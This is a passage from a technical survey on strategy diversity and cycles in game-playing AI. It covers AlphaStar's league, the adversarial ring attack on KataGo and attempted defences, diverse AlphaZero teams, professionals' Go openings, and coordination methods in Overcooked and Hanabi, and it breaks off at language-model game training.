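In Colonel Blotto with ten units and five areas, by contrast, the clusters keep growing as strategies get stronger. An allocation of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 units is equally good in any of its 120 orders, so strong players have to mix many of them. Kuhn poker looked similar.

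### Telling a narrow game from a failure of learning

The same loss of variety can mean different things in different games. A Blotto program that settles on one allocation has failed to learn the game, because some other allocation beats it. In a game with a narrow top, a program may drop most of its strategies because they are worse. A diversity bonus could then make it spend time on strategies that pose no threat to a good opponent. Even a narrow top can hold more than one strategy. In 3 × 3 Go, the strongest cluster that Czarnecki and colleagues found contained several.

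Training a new opponent only to beat the finished program is a more direct test of whether narrowing did harm than counting the program's strategies. AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful over time, which is evidence that its narrowing was at least partly harmless. But the exploiters had limited training time, started from human play and were trained with the same penalty for moving away from it. They probably explored few of the strategies that people never use. Researchers later found strategies of that kind that beat superhuman Go programs.

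*VGC-Bench* (2025) reports the opposite result for programs that play competitive Pokémon battles, trained in four versions with different numbers of teams. The best program overall beat an intermediate player in all five of their matches and won some matches against a player who had qualified for the World Championships. But a new program trained only to beat it won nearly 100% of the time after 3 million training steps, as did programs trained against the best program in each of the other three versions. Strong human players also learned to beat the best program overall after enough games in a row. If these programs had settled on a narrow style of play, the structure of the game would be a poor explanation for it.

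### Does the shape come from the sample?

A sample of players can look like a spinning top even if the game doesn't, as Czarnecki and colleagues concede for AlphaStar. None of AlphaStar's players ever tried to lose, so the bottom of the shape should have been missing. It appeared because every later player had trained to beat the earliest ones, which had never trained to defend themselves. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore say the shape describes AlphaStar's league more than StarCraft II itself.

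Their sampling method also narrows the top in some of the board games. Many of the 50 versions of a program differ only in the random moves they make when their search doesn't reach the end of the game. In tic-tac-toe, which lasts at most nine moves, the versions that search nine moves ahead never need a random move, so they all play identically and count as one strategy. Weaker programs make more random moves, which produces more variety.

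Random numbers can also produce the spinning-top shape. Czarnecki and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated strategies a strength drawn from a bell curve and added random noise to each match-up. The shape appeared because most strategies had middling strength and were close enough for the noise to create cycles. They offer this as a simple model of games of skill, but it also shows that a sample can have this shape simply because many of its strategies are middling.

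They also calculated, without sampling, how long a cycle the message-passing construction guarantees in tic-tac-toe among all players who search at least a given distance ahead. The guaranteed length fell rapidly as that distance increased. This supports the idea of a narrow top, but it gives only a minimum length and covers only a very simple game.

Sanjaya and colleagues objected that programs may play quite differently from people, so they looked for the shape in more than a billion human chess games. They found it in every year from 2013 to 2020, with the most cycling among players rated about 1300 to 1700. They suggest that players get stuck at these ratings because they meet so many styles that counter their own. The simple learner from the earlier study also succeeded on these data if it started with at least 50 strategies.

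However, a "strategy" in their analysis is a whole group of players with similar ratings, which hides differences in style. Chance can also create cycles between neighbouring groups. If two groups are ten rating points apart, the stronger should score about 51.4%. In 100 games without draws, the weaker group would still come out ahead about 35% of the time by luck. Where two groups had never met, Sanjaya and colleagues estimated the result from the ratings, which can't produce a cycle. Missing match-ups are most likely at the extremes, where there are few players, so this method could itself make the top and bottom look narrow. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, but it also groups players by rating.

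Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, avoided rating groups by comparing individual players. They used 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games from StarCraft tournaments. For each game, they gave every player two numbers, u and v, and modelled the probability that player i beats player j as

σ(uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The model is a version of the disc game. If v is positive for every player, the players form a ranking with no cycles. Otherwise the model may contain cycles.

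Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the model was fully transitive. StarCraft was mostly transitive, but less so than chess, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. StarCraft II may therefore be wider than chess at the highest skill levels. The data include too few weak players to show how much it narrows as skill rises. They also combine all of a player's strategies and races, which probably hides some cycles.

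*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) used AlphaStar's payoff table to compare players from early, middle and late training. The results broadly supported the spinning top, although the game also contained significant cycling. Because the analysis used the same table, it shares any bias from how DeepMind produced the players. There is good evidence that AlphaStar's main agents cycled much less than its exploiters, but weaker evidence that StarCraft II as a whole has a narrow top.

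### League training in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems still use parts of AlphaStar's method, usually on a smaller scale. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) still prioritises which saved copies of the learner to use as opponents, and adds simple scripted opponents. It also gives the program commands, such as to build more workers, and chooses them at random early in training so that the program practises the whole range. These random commands serve a similar purpose to AlphaStar's human build orders, but don't need human games.

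Other systems replace the exploiters with a fixed set of varied opponents. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing program races against its own past versions 75% of the time and against one of 20 fixed opponents the rest of the time. Four of the 20 trained only for fast laps and ignore other racers. The fixed opponents are meant to create situations that self-play rarely produces, since copies of one program tend to race alike.

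*AlphaExploitem* (2026) does something similar in poker, training a program against a league of strong opponents, its own past versions and players deliberately designed to make typical human mistakes. The program learns from these varied opponents to recognise and exploit weak play as well as to defend itself. An equilibrium strategy would avoid losing to any of them but would not take full advantage of their mistakes.

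Training against more varied opponents doesn't always help. *StarCraft+* (2025) tested programs in small StarCraft battles against the game's built-in opponent. Varied training improved the results in most cases, but in one battle a program trained only against the built-in opponent won every time, while the one with varied training did slightly worse. A program that will only face one known opponent has little reason to prepare for others.

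## Go and chess programs: what self-play leaves undiscovered

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. In normal play it is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo, much like the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. This adversary won about 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human beginners can beat it. It wins by steering KataGo into positions that self-play had almost never produced.

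### How the adversary learned to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to enclose more of the board than the opponent. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo picks its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

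The adversary had a design similar to KataGo's but started with a random network, and it played all its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo. A Go program normally searches ahead assuming its opponent chooses moves the way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

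An untrained program loses every game to KataGo and gets little useful feedback. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversary against an early version of KataGo first, moved to stronger versions as the adversary improved, and then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited a loophole in the scoring by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. To close the loophole, they restricted when KataGo could pass, then trained a second adversary with about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training used. This one exploited a flaw in how KataGo evaluates the board.

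### The ring that KataGo fails to defend

The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually join up in a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save its stones with moves that a person who had played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere. It often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the adversary captures the ring and takes a decisive lead.

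The ring shape itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in each of several positions of this kind, which broke the ring without changing the best move or which groups were safe. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions completely differently.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
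| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps but is impractical. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Even when Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it chose a losing move every time.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. The trick also worked against Leela Zero, another self-taught program, so the flaw is not unique to KataGo.

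### Is this a real cycle?

A member of the team who was new to Go beat the adversary in both their games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary then played more than 2,300 games on the public server and ranked about 17 kyu, a novice level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs who don't know the ring trick, and those amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary's role is similar to that of C in the earlier five-strategy game, where C beats only the prevailing strategy.

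If these three were the only strategies, and amateurs always beat the adversary and always lost to KataGo, each would be played about a third of the time at equilibrium. Nash clustering would then put the amateur in the top cluster with KataGo.

The cycle would disappear if someone added a version of KataGo that defended its rings, since that version would beat all three. Unlike Blotto players, Go players can see everything the opponent has done, so in principle there is a fixed way to play that no opponent can exploit. The cycle therefore shows only that KataGo is further from the best play than its results against people suggest, not that the best play in Go is varied.

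Wang and colleagues present their result as a problem for the spinning-top account, which implies that cycles should be rare among players as strong as KataGo. But the adversary is not a strong player by any general measure, so a sample of skilled players would have excluded it. The account could be right about skilled players and still poorly predict how safe a program is from an opponent trained to beat it.

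### Why self-play missed the flaw

Self-play would reveal the flaw only if one copy of KataGo built a group that looked lost, let the other copy surround it, and then attacked the surrounding ring. This plan would lose against an opponent that defended properly. Both copies also use the same network, so if it rates the ring as safe, neither copy is likely to attack or defend it, and the mistake goes unpunished.

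David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested to Wang and colleagues that Go programs struggle to judge ring-shaped groups, which are very rare in normal play. KataGo therefore had few examples to learn from. Its self-play results could not reveal the problem either, because a program playing its own copy wins half its games whatever mistakes the two share.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already introduced one of them in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. They later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. The defended program stopped losing to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat it with different rings.

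One new adversary used a different trick, called the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing as training the KataGo version it beat.

In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. By the end it beat every earlier adversary, but it still often lost to the last one, which had trained against the final version of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It did well against the defended program at moderate search and used less than 5% as much computing.

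The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, the usual choice for Go. A convolutional network builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might learn a way of judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search it reached the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness.

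| Defence | Attack | Search by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | Gift | 512 visits | 91% |
| The same | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | New ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
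| Vision transformer | New ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it used a lot of search, but each protected it mainly against attacks it had already faced. The rings differ in size, in the shape of the group inside and in the stones around them. A person who understands the trick can defend against all the variants about equally well, whereas KataGo seems to have to learn many of them separately. Finding attacks also takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

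Changing the network did not remove the flaw, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, since practising against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. They suggest population methods such as PSRO as a possible remedy, but did not test them. AlphaStar's exploiters are some evidence for this idea, but the nine-round defence, which already resembled a small league with one exploiter, wasn't enough.

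In March 2026, KataGo's training site released a strong new network, trained mostly on the project's public data with a new optimiser. Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo only up to the May 2024 version, so their results don't cover this network. It probably has the same weakness, since earlier versions that had trained on ring positions still lost to new adversaries.

### A chess team rewarded for playing differently

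AlphaZero, the program that Tomašev and colleagues used to test new chess rules, also fails on some kinds of position. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) gave a version of it two sets of puzzles that are hard for chess programs, and it solved 11.8% of one set and 3.6% of the other. After they let it play games against itself from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, it solved 76% and 96%. AlphaZero could evidently learn these positions by trial and error, but ordinary self-play had not led it to them. Practice on one kind of position barely helped with another, which resembles KataGo's difficulty with new rings.

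Zahavy and colleagues then trained a team of ten players, which share one network and differ only in a label that tells the network which player it is. Let ψᵢ describe the average position in player i's games, including how often each type of piece stands on each square. Let d be the distance from ψᵢ to ψⱼ, where j is the team-mate whose average is closest. The diversity term for player i is

0.5d² − 0.2d⁵/ℓ³

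where ℓ is a distance that the researchers choose. The slope of this expression is d(1 − d³/ℓ³), which is positive when d is less than ℓ and negative when it is greater. A player therefore gains by moving away from its nearest team-mate until they are ℓ apart, and loses by going further. Without such a limit, training tends to produce players that are either strong or different, but not both.

To apply this during a game, the program gives player i a bonus for each position it reaches:

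(1 − d³/ℓ³) φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Here φ describes the current position in the same terms as ψ. When d is below ℓ, the bonus is larger for positions that are more typical of player i than of its nearest team-mate. The full reward is λ times the game result plus (1 − λ) times the bonus. Player 0 has λ = 1, so its reward is the game result alone. Together, the team played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

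The ten players acquired some recognisable habits. One castled later than the others, and another usually developed a bishop on the side of the board. But they agreed on most opening moves. When they searched deeply, they together chose an average of only 1.65 different moves per position across 3,233 opening positions.

### More diversity or more attempts?

Player 0 alone matched or beat AlphaZero on most of five puzzle sets. Zahavy and colleagues then had all ten players search each puzzle and used a rule to pick one answer from their estimates of the position. At the largest search setting, this method raised the share of puzzles solved by 9.2 percentage points over player 0 alone on a set of 200 that chess enthusiasts had collected because computers had trouble solving them. The gain was 1.7 points on another set and close to zero on the other three.

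Sometimes a player on the team found a solution that the rule didn't pick. On a set of 15 hard puzzles, picking by the rule scored no better than player 0 alone, but counting a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players solved it raised the score by 11 points.

A team of ten players also gets ten attempts at each puzzle, and extra attempts could help even if the players were identical. Zahavy and colleagues tested this possibility by letting player 0 search the same puzzle repeatedly with different random choices. Given the same number of attempts, the varied team solved more puzzles than player 0 at every team size and search budget they tried. This is good evidence that the differences between players matter, although the comparison covered only one of the five puzzle sets.

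Another comparison is less convincing. Pooling the answers of three separately trained AlphaZeros worked better than using just one, so the randomness of training already creates some useful variety. Pooling three of the diverse teams worked better still, but each team had five players, so this compares 15 players with three.

The team also played matches against AlphaZero from 74 openings, most of which gave one side a strong advantage so that fewer games would end in draws.

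| Who played for the team | Win rate | Elo advantage over AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 in every opening | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| A player chosen for each opening | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| The best choice with hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

Player 0 alone accounted for 29.6 points of the 50-point advantage, without any selection between players. Zahavy and colleagues think it benefited from more varied games and opponents during training. That is plausible, but they trained each system only once at this scale, so part of the 29.6 points could be due to chance in training.

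Choosing a player for each opening added another 20.7 points. Zahavy and colleagues based the choice on each player's results in hundreds of other games from the same opening against the same AlphaZero. The gain shows that the players had different strengths, but a team facing a new opponent would have less evidence for choosing a player.

They also tried more elaborate ways of matching training opponents and found no substantial benefit over plain self-play. They suggest this is because chess is largely transitive. They tested the varied team on puzzles and ordinary matches, so the results don't show whether a specially trained adversary would find it harder to beat.

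### Do Go programs make people play alike?

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and professionals soon began to study with similar programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*). After AlphaGo, professionals made better decisions and played more moves not seen in earlier games. According to Scientific American, these novel moves now improved the quality of play more than familiar moves did, and memorising new sequences could not fully explain the improvement.

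In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that professionals also came to play more alike. They studied corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fight. From 2003 to 2016, the four most common patterns made up between 8% and 13% of play each year. After the first strong program became publicly available in February 2017, their share rose to as much as 37%.

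The sum of the squared shares rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so one divided by this sum, the measure used earlier for Magic decks, fell from about 200 patterns to 20. The pattern that became most popular had almost never appeared before 2017. The new patterns also gave the two players more even chances, so professionals seem to have converged on them because they were better.

The strongest players converged most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that the best players understand the programs' moves well enough to use them.

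Novelty and convergence can rise together because games can differ more from earlier games while becoming more like others played at the same time. Suppose players use 100 patterns equally often, then all switch to five new ones, also used equally often. The first games after the switch contain many novel moves, but the effective number of patterns has fallen from 100 to 5.

That can't be the whole explanation, because novelty kept increasing after the new patterns had become familiar. Players can also begin with the same corner pattern and then do something new elsewhere on the board. *PGD* (2022), a study of a large collection of professional games, found that players' agreement with programs rose sharply for the first 50 moves of a game but much less for later moves, where the programs are harder to imitate. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the corner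 patterns and more on later stages of the game, which they can't prepare in advance.

Those later stages have also become more complicated. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fates of different groups and contested areas depend on one another. Since 2016, professionals have left more of these connected fights unresolved at once than earlier players did. But the increase began around 2008, so AlphaGo and its successors can't have caused all of it.

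The change in variety also depends on what is measured, since variety in the corner patterns collapsed while variety in the first two moves increased slightly. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) measured variety in more than 118,000 games since 1600, mainly by the first two moves. The effective number of openings was lowest in 2012 and then rose moderately after strong programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to normal.

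Beheim also found that opening variety had been falling since the 1980s, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) uses this to argue that researchers need to separate the effect of the programs from the effect of the networks that spread their ideas. None of these studies has a comparison group of professionals without access to programs. Still, the corner patterns had been stable for more than a decade before they suddenly changed in 2017, so the programs are the most likely main cause of that convergence.

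Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, chooses the same move as Go programs just over 37% of the time. This figure probably understates the programs' influence, since a program may rate several moves as almost equally good.

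## Overcooked: cooperative agents that settle on one convention

A cooperative program can fail even with a partner who is trying to help, because the two may have learned different ways of sharing the work. Researchers often study this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs share a kitchen and a score. Programs that learn the game by self-play do well with copies of themselves but often badly with people or other programs.

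### Many ways to share a kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the research version. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. In one kitchen, the Coordination Ring, the chefs share a narrow loop and get in each other's way unless both go round it in the same direction. If a successful trip is worth 1, the score that both chefs receive is:

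| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 1 | 0 |
| Anticlockwise | 0 | 1 |

As with driving on the left or the right, neither direction is dominant, and either can become a convention, an arbitrary but shared solution to a coordination problem. If x is the share of clockwise play, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

The threshold is one half, so a program that happens to start out going clockwise 51% of the time ends up always going clockwise, and one that starts at 49% ends up always going anticlockwise.

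Suppose one pair of programs has settled on clockwise and another on anticlockwise. Both pairs score 1, but if they swap members, both new pairs score 0. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where strategies from different equilibria can be combined without changing either player's score. An opponent's mistake in such a game can only help the other player, but in a cooperative game a partner's unexpected move lowers the score for both.

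Carroll and colleagues saw these failures when people played with self-play programs. In the Coordination Ring, the programs usually expected movement in one direction and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In another kitchen, the programs used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

### Swapping the partners

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten programs separately in each of the five standard kitchens, then paired every program with all the others. The last two columns below come from a second set of programs trained with a different method.

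| Kitchen | Own copy | Other programs | Own copy, varied starts | Other programs, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The first two kitchens probably have few good ways to play, so separate runs arrive at compatible ones. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, some mixed pairs failed completely.

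Gessler and colleagues attribute most of these failures to unfamiliar positions rather than incompatible conventions. A program may stop working because its partner has left a plate on an unusual counter, even though it could still make the soup. To test this, they started training from positions saved from games between different programs, but each program still trained only with itself.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners almost disappeared in Forced Coordination, but about 60% of it remained in the Coordination Ring, where the choice of direction matters most, and about 40% in Counter Circuit. All ten programs also drew their starting positions from the same pool, which may have made their behaviour more similar.

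Conventions matter more when one player has to tell the other something. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one chef can see the recipe. Programs trained by self-play developed signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, which other programs misread. In the simplest of these kitchens, they scored 154 with the partners they had trained with and −55 with others. Varying the starting positions raised the score with others only to −17.

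### What separate training runs settle on

In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training many programs from different random starting points, or seeds, is enough to produce many conventions. In their task, two players score only if they meet at the same one of four landmarks. They ran the experiment five times with four seeds each and recorded which landmark each self-play policy chose most often.

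Only one of the five runs covered all four landmarks. Three runs covered three, and in the remaining run all four policies chose the western landmark. The average was 2.8 landmarks per run.

Teiletche and colleagues call this collapse, but it is almost exactly what chance would produce. Four policies choosing independently and evenly among four landmarks would cover 2.73 on average, and all four would choose the same one in 1 run out of 64. The result shows that nothing makes separate seeds settle on different conventions, but it doesn't show that they tend toward the same one. More seeds would solve the problem in this task, since with 32 the chance of missing a landmark would be about 1 in 2,500.

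In Overcooked, the policies did favor the same steps. Fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up 80% of the steps that self-play pairs completed, while fetching dishes made up 10% and taking soup out of the pot 3%. Some imbalance is unavoidable, because each soup needs three onions and even perfect play would spend six of its ten steps on them. But serving rounded to 0% of the steps for all 20 policies. The pairs earned points for each step, so they could score without finishing a soup. They seem to have learned only the first half of the task, which is as much a failure to learn as a narrow convention.

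*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports more variety between seeds, with a wide range of movement patterns among self-play programs in Overcooked. The two findings are compatible, because chefs can take different routes through a kitchen while doing the same part of the work.

### Other-Play: removing arbitrary choices

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to stop programs from relying on arbitrary conventions. In their example, two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Programs trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two trained separately match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one that strangers can identify without agreeing beforehand, and if both choose it they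 score 0.9 every time.

Other-Play finds such choices by training each player with a partner whose view of the game has been randomly relabelled. If J is the expected score and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, the two players' policies π₁ and π₂ maximise

the average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Hu and colleagues applied this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. In each training game, the method shuffles the card colours separately for each player. A secret rule such as "a blue hint means play your fifth card" then stops working, because the partner may see blue as red.

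Without Other-Play, the basic self-play programs averaged 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with separately trained ones. Other-Play barely changed the average with their own partners but raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.32. That average rose to 22.07 when the programs were also trained to predict whether their cards were playable.

Twenty people from a board game club then averaged 15.75 when playing with the best Other-Play program and 9.15 with an earlier self-play program. The two programs came from different training runs, so Other-Play may not explain the whole difference. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with programs that differed only in their seed, so success with other programs is a poor guide to success with people.

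Other-Play can't help when every option is equally arbitrary. In the clockwise and anticlockwise table, swapping the two labels leaves the game unchanged, and every strategy scores one half on average under Other-Play's objective. Chefs in a real kitchen can do better by watching which way their partner goes.

The method also needs a list of valid relabellings. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that these are computationally hard to find, and instead train a series of programs together, each learning to respond to the one below it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a broader class of relabellings.

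### Fictitious Co-Play: many partners at different stages

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, took the opposite approach, which is to expose a program to many conventions so that it learns to follow its partner's. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), works as follows:

1. Train 32 programs separately by self-play, each from a different seed.
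2. Save three copies of each: one before training, one when it reaches half its final score, and one at the end.
3. Freeze all 96 copies so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new program to score as well as possible with partners drawn at random from the 96.

Because the partners can't change, the new program has to adapt to them.

The early copies were essential. Paired with a program trained to imitate people, FCP averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 when it had trained with finished partners alone. Paired with partners that moved at random, it averaged 8.6 and 1.0, respectively. In a study with 114 people, teams with an FCP program delivered more soups than teams with any other program tested, and people preferred FCP as a partner.

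Saving earlier copies mostly adds variety in skill. In the two-direction example, a program that starts at 51% clockwise might later reach 75% and finally 100%. Copies from all three stages lean clockwise, so only another seed could teach a partner to deal with someone who goes anticlockwise. The early copies are still useful because they hesitate and make mistakes. People in the study stood still much of the time, which a program trained only with finished partners would rarely have seen.

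### Partners that sabotage the game

A more direct way to get different conventions is to reward new partners for working badly with existing ones. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes how this goes wrong. A program can learn to place a plate somewhere odd at the start of the game, then cooperate if its partner picks up the plate and sabotage the game if not. It then appears to have a new convention, although it cooks the same way as before. Training with such a partner teaches nothing about people, who don't behave like this.

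Their method, CoMeDi, removes the sign that triggers the sabotage. It trains partners one at a time, and each new partner π maximises

J(π, π) − α J(π, π\*) + β J_M(π, π\*)

where π\* is the existing partner that works best with π, and α and β are weights. The first term rewards playing well with a copy of itself, and the second penalises compatibility with π\*. The third, J_M, comes from games that begin with a random mixture of moves from the two kinds of pairing. At a random moment, π takes over both players, and only the score after that point counts. A program that sabotages the opening may therefore have to finish the same game with itself, so sabotage no longer pays.

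Sarkar and colleagues tested the remedy on a game in which two players move along a line and score by landing on the same spot. Without the third term, a player paired with a program from the other convention deliberately stepped off the line in 16% of games, ending the game with a large loss. With β at 0.25 or more, this never happened. But when β was too large, the new pair followed exactly the same path as the old one in 24% of games.

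They then had 25 people play in the Coordination Ring. People averaged 3.68 with a program trained on CoMeDi's partners, 2.48 when CoMeDi's third term was left out, 2.08 with a program trained by ordinary self-play, and 3.25 with an expert human partner. Covering rare conventions probably explains only part of this gain, since 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found. No one followed a single convention throughout, so handling departures from a convention also mattered.

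### PopGen: describing partners in words

Measures based on actions have the weakness already seen in Colonel Blotto, where programs can earn a diversity bonus for differences that don't matter. Two chefs who carry onions along different routes count as different, although a partner could treat them alike. Teiletche and colleagues therefore start from verbal descriptions of how someone might play:

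1. A language model reads a description of the game and writes many possible playing styles.
2. It keeps the best of them, to exclude styles that are nonsensical or that no real player would plausibly adopt.
3. It writes a short program for each style.
4. A second model watches the program play and judges how often it follows the description.
5. If that is too rare, an adviser model suggests changes and the process returns to step 3.

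A new program then trains with these partners, most often the ones it does worst with. The table compares this program with others trained on partners from CoMeDi, self-play and FCP. The test partners are four hand-written scripts that none of the programs had trained with.

| Test partner in Overcooked | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads onions | 36 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
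| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 242 | 150 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 121 | 86 | 63 | 41 |

The self-play and FCP programs scored nothing with partners who only serve, because they had trained with partners who fetched the onions and so never learned to fetch them. PopGen had the highest average, but CoMeDi did much better with both serving partners. The results varied a lot between the five training runs.

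The comparison is somewhat unfair to FCP, which had only four seeds here instead of 32. The test scripts also resemble PopGen's own partners, since both are programs with a fixed role, whether hand-coded or machine-written. Teiletche and colleagues kept the test styles hidden from the language models, but they did not test PopGen with people.

When the training partners had only one or two styles, every program failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more styles, the worst scores were much better.

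### Partners who want something else

Even a skilled and varied set of training partners can lack the preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where self-play partners all make onion soup because it is the most efficient choice. An FCP program trained with them spoils the soup of a person who prefers to cook with tomatoes. The paper proposes adding partners with such preferences, even though they score lower. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead draws partners from a generative model, which researchers can adjust with a small amount of data from human games.

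More diversity by the usual measures doesn't guarantee better teamwork. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a program with partners from several random seeds and training stages, as in FCP, but in many different randomly generated kitchens. The program also learned to predict what would happen next. In games with 73 people, it scored higher than FCP, CoMeDi and three other methods, even though most of those methods had trained in the two test kitchens and it never had.

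Its partners were less varied than CoMeDi's, scoring 0.30 against 0.43 on a measure of how differently they act in the same situation. The varied kitchens and the prediction task therefore probably account for much of its advantage. Zhang and colleagues also found that a method explicitly rewarding partners for acting differently produced two almost identical partners in Forced Coordination, with a difference of 0.005.

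## Language models that play games and write strategies

Most of the programs in the earlier cases learned largely by playing, but a language model, a program trained to predict text, starts with strategies learned from people's writing. Developers then train it further, either on examples to imitate or by rewarding good answers. Even without an opponent, both kinds of training can leave the model giving one answer where several are equally good. Competition can also narrow the range of strategies when language models write programs that fight one another. The training experiments mostly use small models and simple tasks, so general conclusions would require tests on frontier models.

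### Imitating one good move out of several

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to play tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. One variant uses a 15-cell board. In another, players try to claim the corners of a rectangle on two joined cubes, and in the third, the corners of a square on a 5 × 5 board. A solver listed the best moves in each position, though on the 5 × 5 board it looked only four moves ahead.

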